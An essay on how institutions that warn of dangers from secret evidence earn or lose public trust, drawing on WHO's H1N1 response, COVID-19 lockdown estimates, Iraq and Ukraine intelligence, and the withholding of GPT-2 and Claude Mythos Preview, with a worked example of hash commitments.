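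In June 2010 two investigations suggested that the drug industry had influenced the response to H1N1. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), published in the medical journal BMJ, reported that the expert who wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on antivirals had been receiving fees from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu. The guidance told countries that planned to use such drugs to stockpile them in advance. Two other experts who wrote parts of WHO's pandemic guidelines had also received money from makers of flu drugs or vaccines. They had disclosed such ties in medical journals, but WHO had not published them with its guidelines. The second investigation was by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians. Its *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger and complained that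 large sums had been wasted. Chan replied that commercial interests had not entered her decision "for one second" (FiercePharma, *WHO hits back over H1N1 conflict of interest claims*).

The payments are a good reason to distrust the advice on stockpiling Tamiflu. They are weaker evidence about the declaration, because WHO's official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a virus had spread, and H1N1 clearly qualified. But WHO also gave people reason to suspect the definition when, in early May 2009, it removed a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from one of its web pages without explanation. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story remarked that a virus fitting the new definition but not the old one then appeared almost at once. They blamed the overreaction on rigid planning and rejected the idea of a conspiracy.

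Some of the criticism was mistaken. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer told Cohen and Carter that WHO had no scientific basis for expecting 2 billion cases, and had kept to that figure even after a winter in which only one or two in every 1,000 Australians and New Zealanders caught the virus. That is roughly the share with a confirmed case, but most people with flu never take a test. Researchers who later examined blood samples from 19 countries estimated that about 24% of people had caught the virus, which would mean about 1.6 billion infections if the rest of the world was similar. WHO was roughly right about how many people would catch the virus, but failed to make clear how mild most cases were.

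Because WHO kept the committee's membership secret, nobody outside could test the charge of industry influence. The secrecy also hurt members of WHO's vaccine advisory group, whose names were public. Journalists wrongly assumed that they had advised on the declaration and personally abused them. The group's chair, David Salisbury, told Cohen and Carter that secrecy was right where naming advisers might endanger them, as with bioterrorism, but he saw no such danger in pandemic flu. WHO released the committee members' names on 10 August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over, according to IP-Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over; experts behind response to be revealed* (2010). Sukkar's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (2010) reported that five of the 16 had current or past ties to the industry. If WHO had published this at the start, it could have shown that most members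 had no such ties and asked the other five to stand aside.

WHO concealed the identities of the people who had judged the evidence about the virus and what they stood to gain. Much of the evidence itself was public, so this secrecy was not protecting dangerous information. Listeners need to know who the advisers are and what they stand to gain to estimate how often they would raise the alarm without good cause. Commercial interest raises the same doubt about AI companies that warn about their own models.

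### What the review found

WHO's member states wanted an independent review. Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the swine flu affair with Neustadt three decades earlier, chaired it. His committee heard witnesses in sessions open to the press and had unrestricted access to WHO's internal documents. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements so they could read confidential legal papers. An outside reviewer of secret evidence about AI could work in much the same way.

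The committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence of malfeasance. But it criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of the pandemic's severity, changing its web pages without notice and being slow to admit that it had caused confusion. The report called the wish to protect the secret committee's members understandable but said that secrecy had fed the suspicion that WHO had something to hide. WHO normally names its advisers after they meet, often for a single day, and the report considered this practice unsuitable for a group that would serve for many months.

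The review was not fully independent. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of its 29 members belonged to the roster of experts from which WHO had chosen the emergency committee. One of the 13, John Mackenzie, chaired the emergency committee and resigned from the review before it finished. The review's finding about malfeasance is still more credible than Chan's denial, because its members had read the documents and criticised WHO on other points.

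Trust did fall, at least in the countries where researchers measured it. Bangerter and colleagues (2012) surveyed 602 Swiss residents in spring 2009 and again a year later, and found that trust in almost every institution they asked about had fallen. In France, only about 8% of people had the pandemic vaccine. Peretti-Watel and colleagues (2013) found that the share of French adults with unfavourable views of vaccination in general rose from less than 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Uptake of the ordinary flu vaccine among French people advised to have it fell from about 60% in the winter of the pandemic to about 52% the next winter.

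These figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to the exaggerated danger or the secrecy. Many people also distrusted a vaccine that companies had produced so quickly, and some of that distrust proved justified when researchers in Finland and Sweden linked one brand, Pandemrix, to narcolepsy in children. French opinion had partly recovered by 2016, when about a quarter of adults held unfavourable views.

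The 2009 warning was not strictly a false alarm, because a pandemic did happen. It was not a successful prevention either, because most cases were also mild in Australia and New Zealand, which went through their winter before any vaccine was ready. Ordering vaccine before anyone knew how severe the disease would be was a reasonable precaution, but it would have cost less if the contracts had let governments cancel once they knew.

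### Three million deaths averted, or six thousand

Hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing by March 2020, which made COVID-19 hard to dismiss as imaginary. People argued instead about how much the restrictions achieved. The best-known estimate, by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues at Imperial College London, appeared in Nature that June. It covered 11 European countries, where about 130,000 people had died of COVID-19 by 4 May. The researchers calculated that another 3.1 million people would have died by then without the restrictions, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

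They estimated past infections from recorded deaths. If about 1% of infected people die, roughly three weeks after infection, then 100 deaths today imply about 10,000 infections three weeks ago. They then inferred the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, from how infections changed over time. In their model, R could change only on days when a government introduced a measure, such as closing schools or ordering people to stay at home. R started at about 3.8, and they estimated that lockdown reduced it by 81%. Finally, they simulated the epidemic with no measures, so that it slowed only as the virus ran out of people to infect.

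The imagined epidemic is extreme. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so 3.2 million deaths at a fatality rate of 1% would mean that about 85% of the population had caught the virus by early May. People would have to carry on as normal while millions died. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that people would have become more careful without any orders, and that their figure was therefore probably too high. The range of 2.8 to 3.5 million covers only the uncertainty within the model, so it does not account for this change in behavior.

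Critics also objected that the model's design fixed in advance what could reduce R. If people began staying at home a few days before a lockdown, the model would still attribute the resulting fall in R to the lockdown. Sweden had no lockdown, yet its epidemic slowed as well. Soltesz and colleagues (2020) showed that the model could reproduce this slowdown only by giving Sweden's ban on public events a far greater effect than similar bans had elsewhere. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) applied another Imperial College model, which used data on people's movements, to the same countries. In that model R was already low when most lockdowns began, so the lockdowns seemed to have had little or no benefit. This is not conclusive either, since people may have stayed at home partly because of earlier restrictions or because they knew that a lockdown was coming.

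At the other extreme, the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023) averaged several studies and concluded that lockdowns in spring 2020 prevented about 6,000 deaths in Europe. Epidemiologists criticised how they chose and weighted the studies. But much of the gap between this figure and Flaxman and colleagues' 3.1 million arises because they made different comparisons. Flaxman and colleagues compared all the restrictions with a world in which nobody changed their behaviour, while Herby and colleagues compared strict lockdowns with milder policies like Sweden's.

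Comparisons between countries did not settle the dispute over lockdowns, because each side could choose the countries that supported its view. By the end of June 2020, Sweden had about ten times as many deaths per person as Norway, which had closed down early, but fewer than Britain, Spain or Italy, which had also locked down. That year Christian Drosten, the German virologist who had worried about the prevention paradox, used an old saying, "There is no glory in prevention", to describe the warner's position.

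The warnings of 2020 were right, and prevention saved many lives, since hardly anyone disputes that the virus spread more slowly when people avoided each other. People still dispute how many of those lives government orders saved. Someone who defends a warning by citing the largest available estimate is easy to attack, and listeners who reject the estimate may also reject the much better supported claim that the danger was real.

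### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Sencer and Cooper were proud that they had refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. They thought a number would be unscientific and likely to mislead the public. Tornado research suggests that people can use probability forecasts, and experiments since 1976 have directly tested whether admitting doubt lowers trust.

Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a news item containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with only a statement that it was uncertain. The range made people see the figure as less certain but hardly reduced their trust in it or in its source, while the vague verbal statement reduced trust more.

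The effect of hiding uncertainty depends on whether the claim is later revised. Kreps and Kriner (2020) tested statements about COVID-19 forecasts on more than 6,000 Americans in five survey experiments. Stressing uncertainty lowered trust in some experiments, and playing it down raised support at first. But when participants learned that forecasts had changed, that gain shrank or became a loss. Batteux and colleagues (2022) found much the same among 328 British adults, who read an announcement about a vaccine and later learned that it might work less well than expected. Trust fell more among those who had first read a confident announcement than among those who had read a cautious one.

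In experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust in health authorities but made people less willing to take it. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing. These studies measured survey answers, mostly within minutes, so they provide little evidence about trust over the years of a real pandemic. But they give an institution that expects to warn again a good reason to state its doubts, preferably as a number or a range. Sencer and Millar themselves came to endorse similar advice from a draft American pandemic plan, under which officials were to make clear what they did not know and explain the basis of their assumptions.

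### Setting review points in advance

An honest estimate is of little use if nobody returns to it. In the closing chapter of their study, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that making the vaccine and giving it should have been separate decisions, each with its own deadline. They would have published the assumptions behind each one and answered Alexander's question in advance: which evidence, by when, would change the plan, and to what? They suggest making mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. A plan on these lines might have looked like this:

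| Decision in 1976 | When to decide | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Make vaccine | March | proof that the Fort Dix virus could not spread |
| Prepare clinics and consent forms | July | no new outbreak by the end of the southern winter |
| Vaccinate everyone | at a second outbreak | signs that the disease is mild or the vaccine unsafe |

Stopping would then have been part of the plan, and Ford could have announced it without admitting a mistake. Sencer and Millar likewise concluded that the programme was harder to change or stop because it had become a presidential initiative.

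The main objection is that a trigger may come too late. Sencer's staff rejected storing the vaccine because it took two weeks to work, while air travellers could carry the virus across the country in days. Sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, which is much slower than the virus could travel. COVID-19 showed how much such delays matter, since infections that double every three days grow about tenfold in ten days. Dangers that can grow faster should therefore trigger action at earlier signs, even though earlier signs produce more false alarms.

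Review points are also compatible with secrecy. An AI company that holds back a model can publish the date when it will reconsider and the kind of evidence that would change its decision, such as completed security repairs, without revealing how an attack works. An outside reviewer could then report whether the company had kept to these conditions.

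## Secret intelligence on Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

In 2009 WHO hid its advisers' names, although most of its evidence was public. Intelligence services often have to hide the evidence itself, because publishing it could get an informant killed or show an enemy which telephones are tapped. In February 2003 the United States wrongly warned, on secret evidence, that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons. From December 2021 the United States and Britain correctly warned, again largely on secret evidence, that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine.

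### What Colin Powell showed the United Nations

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. He played recordings of Iraqi officers' conversations and showed satellite photographs of bunkers and trucks. "I cannot tell you everything that we know," he said, but he assured the Council that solid sources backed every statement. According to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), he said Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, on perhaps 18 trucks. He described his main source as a chemical engineer who had supervised one of the factories and was present when an accident killed 12 technicians in 1998. He said three other sources, whom he also did not name, supported this account.

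Prados (2007) points out in *The Record on Curveball* that Powell modelled the speech on Adlai Stevenson's appearance before the Council during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Stevenson could show aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites while keeping a human source secret. Powell had no photographs of the mobile factories, so he showed drawings based on his sources' descriptions.

The engineer, codenamed Curveball, was an Iraqi who had asked for asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence questioned him and passed almost 100 reports to the Americans, but would not let them question him directly, partly because, it said, he spoke no English. The only American official to meet him before the war found that he had a terrible hangover and spoke English very well. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the failure, reported in 2005 that Curveball had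 made his story up. His employer in Iraq had fired him in 1995, and travel records showed that he was out of the country at the time of the supposed accident.

The other three sources had supplied one report each. American intelligence had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, nine months before the speech, but nobody withdrew his report and analysts kept using it. Another took back his story in October 2003. After the invasion, American investigators found no mobile factories and no stockpiles of biological weapons.

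The CIA had a good reason to conceal Curveball's identity, since its officers feared that Iraq would kill the family he had left behind. But Powell could have described the quality of the evidence without identifying anyone, by saying that nobody had verified Curveball's account and that each supporting source had supplied a single report. Shortly before the speech, CIA officers wrote in an internal email that German intelligence could not vouch for the information. They added that neither the Germans nor Curveball would contradict it in public if the Americans didn't name the source, so secrecy made the weak claim less likely to be corrected by those who knew most about it.

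### How the doubts disappeared

Powell did not know any of this, even though he and his staff had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove every doubtful claim from the speech. People at the CIA had doubts, but these became weaker each time someone passed them on.

In December 2002 a CIA manager, Margaret Henoch, argued at a meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by other evidence. Henoch objected that this evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described. The next day an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, wrote him a summary. The assistant began with the statement that an "exhaustive review" had found the source credible, and mentioned further down that German intelligence might be losing confidence in Curveball.

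Henoch's superior, Tyler Drumheller, says he told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by phone the night before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember such a meeting, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball by phone. Prados finds both men's statements hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The commission could not settle who was right, but found no sign that anyone had told Powell.

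Officials left out more doubts when they turned secret assessments into public ones. In October 2002 the American agencies gave their joint judgement of Iraq's weapons in a secret National Intelligence Estimate, and the CIA published a version of it as a white paper. Global Policy Forum reproduces a news report that compares the two.

| Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard and nerve agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
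| "we have little specific information" on the chemical weapons stockpile | left out |

*Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that intelligence officials told Senate investigators they had cut phrases such as "we assess" from the white paper on Iraq "purely for stylistic reasons", because it would present the whole government's view. If that is true, estimates came to be presented as facts without anyone lying. The Senate committee concluded that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

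In Britain, the government's dossier of September 2002 similarly left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence, and it claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. A 2004 inquiry led by Lord Butler found no deliberate distortion. But his committee wrote that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear", as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports. After the inquiry, British analysts began putting a box on the front page of each assessment to explain the strengths and weaknesses of its intelligence, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. A minister who reads only the first page will see the doubts as well as the conclusion.

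### A theory that survived every test

Analysts had good reason to be suspicious of Iraq, which had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. Other countries' intelligence services also believed it still had such weapons. The commission thought this suspicion was a reasonable starting point, but found that analysts had come to treat evidence against it as further proof of Iraqi deception. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes with the exact dimensions of those in its conventional rockets. Most American agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, and treated the rocket explanation as a cover story. The commission called this a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

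Powell's speech had the same fault. He told the Council that inspectors had found nothing in some bunkers because Iraq had cleaned them out just before the visit, and that Iraq had designed its chemical plants so that inspectors would be unlikely to find anything. Both claims could have been true, but under Bayes' rule the failure to find weapons was still slight evidence against the warning. Powell also told the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, which shows that he could mention doubts without exposing a source.

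The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It had no authority to investigate how politicians then used those judgements, so its finding does not clear the Bush administration of exaggerating. The speech did not persuade everyone. The same day, Cirincione (2003) wrote in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* that most countries had heard no new evidence of an urgent danger.

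### Announcing Russia's plans

On 3 December 2021 the Washington Post published declassified American material on the Russian forces near Ukraine, with commercial satellite images, according to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. An American official said that Russia was planning an offensive as soon as early 2022, with an estimated 175,000 troops. In January the British government said that President Vladimir Putin wanted to install a pro-Moscow government in Kyiv. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) explains that the United States disclosed its intelligence to deter the invasion or at least disrupt it.

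Outsiders could check only some of these claims. Private companies sold satellite photographs of the region, so journalists could see the troops. But Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* criticizes the two governments for publishing no evidence for their claims about Russian plots to create a pretext for war. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr (2020) had proposed a stricter standard for cyberattacks, under which a government that publicly blames another state would have to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the accusation.

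On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesperson Ned Price announced that Russia was planning to stage an attack by fake Ukrainian forces, and that one option was a propaganda video with false explosions and corpses (State Department (2022)). Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence. Price said he had "just delivered" it and offered Lee a printout of the briefing, according to Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022). Lee objected that Price had made an allegation and shown nothing to confirm it. "I remember WMDs in Iraq," he said, as Progressive Hub (2022) reports. Price replied that Lee was free to doubt the American and British governments and "find solace" in what the Russians were putting out.

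Lee was right that an announcement is not evidence for itself. It is testimony, and how far people should believe it depends on the speaker's record. Price responded as if Lee's question about evidence were about loyalty. He could have admitted that Lee was right and explained what had changed since 2003, such as how many independent sources the claim had and who had reviewed it.

Several allies were as doubtful as Lee. France and Germany stopped NATO from starting early crisis planning until December, according to Israel Hayom's *Secret intelligence has unusually public role in Ukraine war* (2022). A Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reprinted in Taipei Times (2026), describes how European intelligence services refused to believe that a full-scale invasion was coming. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine was also sceptical. Bayoumi, in *America lied about the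 Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine*, blames the Iraq war for this disbelief. That is probably part of the explanation, but many European officials also could not imagine such a war in the 21st century, according to NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*. Those officials might have doubted even a warner with a perfect record.

On 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack and would do so within days. Russia invaded on 24 February. Most of the doubters fell silent, and France's head of military intelligence soon lost his job. But the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, had made a serious mistake of their own by expecting Russia to win quickly. They knew a lot about Russia's plans but much less about how well Ukraine would fight, so being right about the invasion was not a good reason to trust them about its outcome.

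### Why a dated forecast can earn trust

A listener who can't see a government's sources can still see whether its forecasts come true. A correct forecast is weaker evidence of good sources if it was likely to come true anyway. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the government has good sources and a 50% chance that it is only guessing. The percentages in the next two columns are invented, and Bayes' rule gives the last two.

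| Forecast | Chance of coming true with good sources | Chance of coming true with a guess | Belief in the sources if it comes true | Belief in the sources if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia will threaten Ukraine this year | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Russia will invade with a large army by the end of March | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

The vague forecast is almost sure to come true, so people have little reason to trust the government more when it does. The specific forecast fails 40% of the time even with good sources, but 95% of the time when the government is guessing. If the government expects people to remember a mistake, its willingness to make the specific forecast is therefore some evidence that it has good sources.

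Predicting too precise a date can be a mistake, though. Some news reports, citing American officials, had named 16 February as a possible day for the invasion. When that day passed without an invasion, Russian officials mocked the warnings. A range of dates with a probability would have been safer, and still specific enough to be proved wrong.

Detail alone does not make a claim credible. Powell's speech was full of it, including the claim that the factories always started production on Thursdays at midnight, and detail was one of the main reasons analysts had believed Curveball. But few listeners could check what happened on those Thursdays, so a liar could have invented such details with little risk of being caught. Biden's forecast had little detail, but anyone with a television could see within days whether it was right. A specific forecast also protects people from bluffing better than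 from honest mistakes. American officials sincerely believed that Iraq had the weapons. If they had forecast that troops would find them by a certain date, the forecast would have been proved wrong only after the invasion.

### Plans that disclosure may have stopped

The fake video that Price described never appeared. He said the government had declassified the information to deter Russia from using the video, the Washington Examiner reported. The King's College London essay *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public* calls this the "self-negating risk" of such warnings, because a warning that deters the act it predicts will seem to have been wrong.

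Suppose a listener thought there was a 60% chance that the plan was real, and an 80% chance that Russia would drop a real plan once it was exposed. When no video appears, the listener's estimate that the plan was real should fall only to about 55%. The missing video is therefore weak evidence against Price, and it doesn't support him. INSS (2022), an Israeli research institute, judged that exposure had not deterred the invasion but had apparently led Russia to cancel some covert operations. The "apparently" is needed because nobody outside a few governments can tell a cancelled plot from one that never existed.

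A warner can reduce this problem by also making forecasts that disclosure is unlikely to change. A video is easy to cancel, but a country that has moved well over 100,000 troops to a border can't easily hide them or send them home. The invasion also made the claim about the video somewhat more believable, because it showed that the Americans had good access to Russian planning. This support is limited, since the two claims may have come from different sources.

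It also helps if the public can see the preparations. In September 2023 the White House disclosed a Serbian military build-up near Kosovo to press Serbia to back down, after officials, according to Time, had edited the details to hide their sources. Serbia soon withdrew some of its troops. It denied that it had ever meant to invade, and the withdrawal could not prove that it had, but the troops had undoubtedly been there. For a secret plot, a government could give the evidence to an outside reviewer on the day it makes the accusation and publish it once the source is safe. People could then judge the claim even if the plot never went ahead.

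### Whether released intelligence persuades people

Experiments suggest that the public pays attention to the kind of doubts that officials removed in 2002. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes how Ryan Shandler and two colleagues asked 2,025 people to choose between responses to imaginary cyberattacks. In one typical choice, intelligence agencies were 70% certain that China had carried out an attack, or 40% certain that Britain had. Support for retaliation fell as the stated certainty fell. Cutting "we assess" from a public document can therefore affect whether people support using force.

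The effect of an accusation also depends on who makes it. Chaudoin and Lim ran large survey experiments in India, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia, in which people read that Russia had broken international law. The accusation persuaded some groups when it came from the International Criminal Court, but when it came from the United States it failed to persuade and often backfired, because people did not find the United States credible as an accuser. A government with a poor reputation may therefore do better to let someone else present its evidence. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) found in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that commercial satellite images, one such alternative, can shift public opinion by giving people a separate check on what their leaders say.

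People tolerate some kinds of secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick 2023) found that Americans generally disliked secret negotiations, but tolerated them more when the talks involved sensitive information and less when the government wanted to avoid criticism. Secrecy can also make people too trusting. In two national survey experiments, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found that statements from unnamed officials could raise support for military action, because people took them as a sign that the action was succeeding.

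These experiments mostly measure immediate reactions to invented situations. Real audiences have long-standing opinions of the agencies, or none at all. In yearly surveys since 2017, 20% to 24% of Americans had no view of their intelligence agencies or knew too little to form one, according to Lawfare's *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)*. Support among Democrats rose after Biden's election, so trust depends partly on which party is in power.

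### Who could check an AI company's secret evidence

The public knows how the Iraq warning went wrong because investigators had the power to find out. UN inspectors were in Iraq before the war, and American teams searched the country afterwards. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a permanent committee, has a duty to oversee the agencies under a 1976 resolution cited in its *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). Its staff reviewed over 45,000 documents and interviewed more than 200 people for its first report on Iraq, in 2004, according to the Acronym Institute. The WMD Commission could read every document the agencies had used, including articles from the president's daily intelligence briefing.

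Most people and companies that warn about AI have no equivalent. Some companies show part of their evidence to an outside group such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and governments occasionally vouch for a secret finding, as they did over encryption in December 2026. But a reviewer that depends on a company's permission can't demand documents the company wants to withhold.

Access to secrets would not be enough either. In September 2002 Tenet told senators on the intelligence committee, who had clearance to see secrets, that "we know" Iraq had mobile production units for biological weapons. Powell later gave the public the same false assurance. Investigators discovered how much of the claim depended on one man only when they read the original reports and messages. A reviewer of an AI warning should therefore see the original test results as well as the company's summary, and talk to the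 employees who disagreed with it. They should also check whether several alarming results come from separate tests or from the same one.

AI warnings are also usually less specific than the warnings about Ukraine. For example, "AI could soon help people carry out terrible attacks" gives no date and would be hard to prove wrong. A company that withholds a dangerous model could instead forecast that a freely available model will match the withheld model's score on a named test within 12 months. Anyone could check the forecast a year later, and it would reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack. It would test the company's judgement of how fast the ability is spreading, but not its claim that the ability is dangerous.

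## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, two AI models held back as dangerous

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The two companies made different claims, and outsiders could check far more of Anthropic's, but many people remember the GPT-2 decision as a false alarm and cite it when they dismiss later warnings.

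### GPT-2 and its staged release

GPT-2 could continue any text a user gave it. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects, but sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could build a copy anyway, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion about what AI developers should publish.

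OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, so that it and its research partners could look for misuse before each release. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The last column shows the average credibility rating that people in a Cornell University survey gave each version's text.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
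|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 |

The small gap between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which was not enough to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

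Critics had objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the results. Others thought withholding the model was pointless. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and within days two recent computer science graduates published a full-size copy trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI still waited until November to release the original so that it could finish testing a staged release.

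### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, warning that it could be misused. Sceptics usually say that OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release, released it nine months later, and nothing happened. OpenAI's statement was more hesitant than that, but no wave of GPT-2 propaganda or fraud followed. The staged release cannot explain this, since anyone could download the full model from November 2019, so the warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm.

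OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was better as a forecast of where the technology was heading than as a description of GPT-2 itself. In 2024 OpenAI reported that influence campaigns from Russia, China and Iran had used its models, by then much stronger than GPT-2, although the campaigns had not reached many people. Much of the argument over GPT-2 comes from confusing three claims that need different evidence.

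| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| This model is dangerous | People get free access to it and do little harm |
| We could not rule out that it is dangerous | Evidence available at the time already ruled it out |
| A later model may be dangerous | Much stronger models spread and do little harm |

OpenAI made the second and third claims in 2019, but newspapers mostly reported the first. The second claim, that OpenAI could not rule out danger, warns of a small risk, so a single outcome without harm does not disprove it. But a developer can say the same of almost any model. The claim is informative only if the developer also says which test results would have ruled out danger. OpenAI came close to this in November, when it used the credibility scores to justify the release, but it had not set a threshold in advance.

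Holding back the full GPT-2 model did little harm to research, since other researchers could study the smaller versions while they waited. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of serious misuse could therefore justify the delay. The damage to OpenAI's credibility was probably greater.

### What Anthropic claimed and withheld

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was already dangerous. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers.

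An attacker who finds a flaw in software still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though in a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

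Anthropic withheld the model and the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had repaired them yet. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before other developers had equally capable models, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similarly limited release.

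The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it sensible to let the largest software makers repair their products first. But Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, pointed out that the model would probably be weakest on unusual software, such as medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could still use the model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers lacked the knowledge to look for. Anthropic widened access during the year, and by October security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including a successor to Mythos Preview.

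### How a hash commitment works

Carlini and colleagues admitted that the secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hash commitments. These are short codes computed from a secret text, which let its owner show later that the same text already existed when the code was published. Anthropic lists 15 of them, for reports and exploits covering browsers, operating systems, smartphones and other software.

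In a simplified example, suppose a researcher has found a flaw in a program called LOCK and wants to prove later that she knew about it today. She uses a public rule to turn the program's name into a code. She numbers the letters of the alphabet from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts with a total of 0. For each letter in the name, she multiplies the total by 31, adds the letter's number, divides by 997 and keeps only the remainder as the new total.

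1. She adds two random letters, QZ, to her secret and gets LOCKQZ.
2. She applies the rule. The total goes from 12 to 387, 36, 130, 59 and finally 858.
3. She publishes 858 where many people will see it and can note the date.
4. After the makers have repaired the program, she publishes LOCKQZ. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get 858.

The random letters stop people from guessing the secret. Without them, the code would be 130, and an attacker could try likely program names until one matched. DOOR gives 464, but LOCK gives 130. Anthropic's description of its method does not mention a random string, but its reports are long and technical, so an attacker could hardly guess the exact text of one.

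The toy rule has only 997 possible codes, which makes cheating easy. DOORSX also gives 858, so the researcher could later pretend she had found a flaw in DOOR. Anthropic used a version of the standard function SHA-3 that has 2²²⁴ possible codes, or about 27 followed by 66 zeros. Nobody has published a way to find two texts that give the same SHA-3 code.

Even a perfect commitment proves only that someone had a particular text by a particular date. The text could be wrong or trivial, and Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, can show that a secret claim is true. A commitment is mainly useful later, when the warner reveals the text and others can test it. Anthropic promised to reveal each text within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers. On 17 July the post still showed only the codes for all 15.

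By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 commitments, and the company had published details of dozens of the flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The dates in the ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code, so a sceptic should count only from the day when someone outside the company could have saved a copy.

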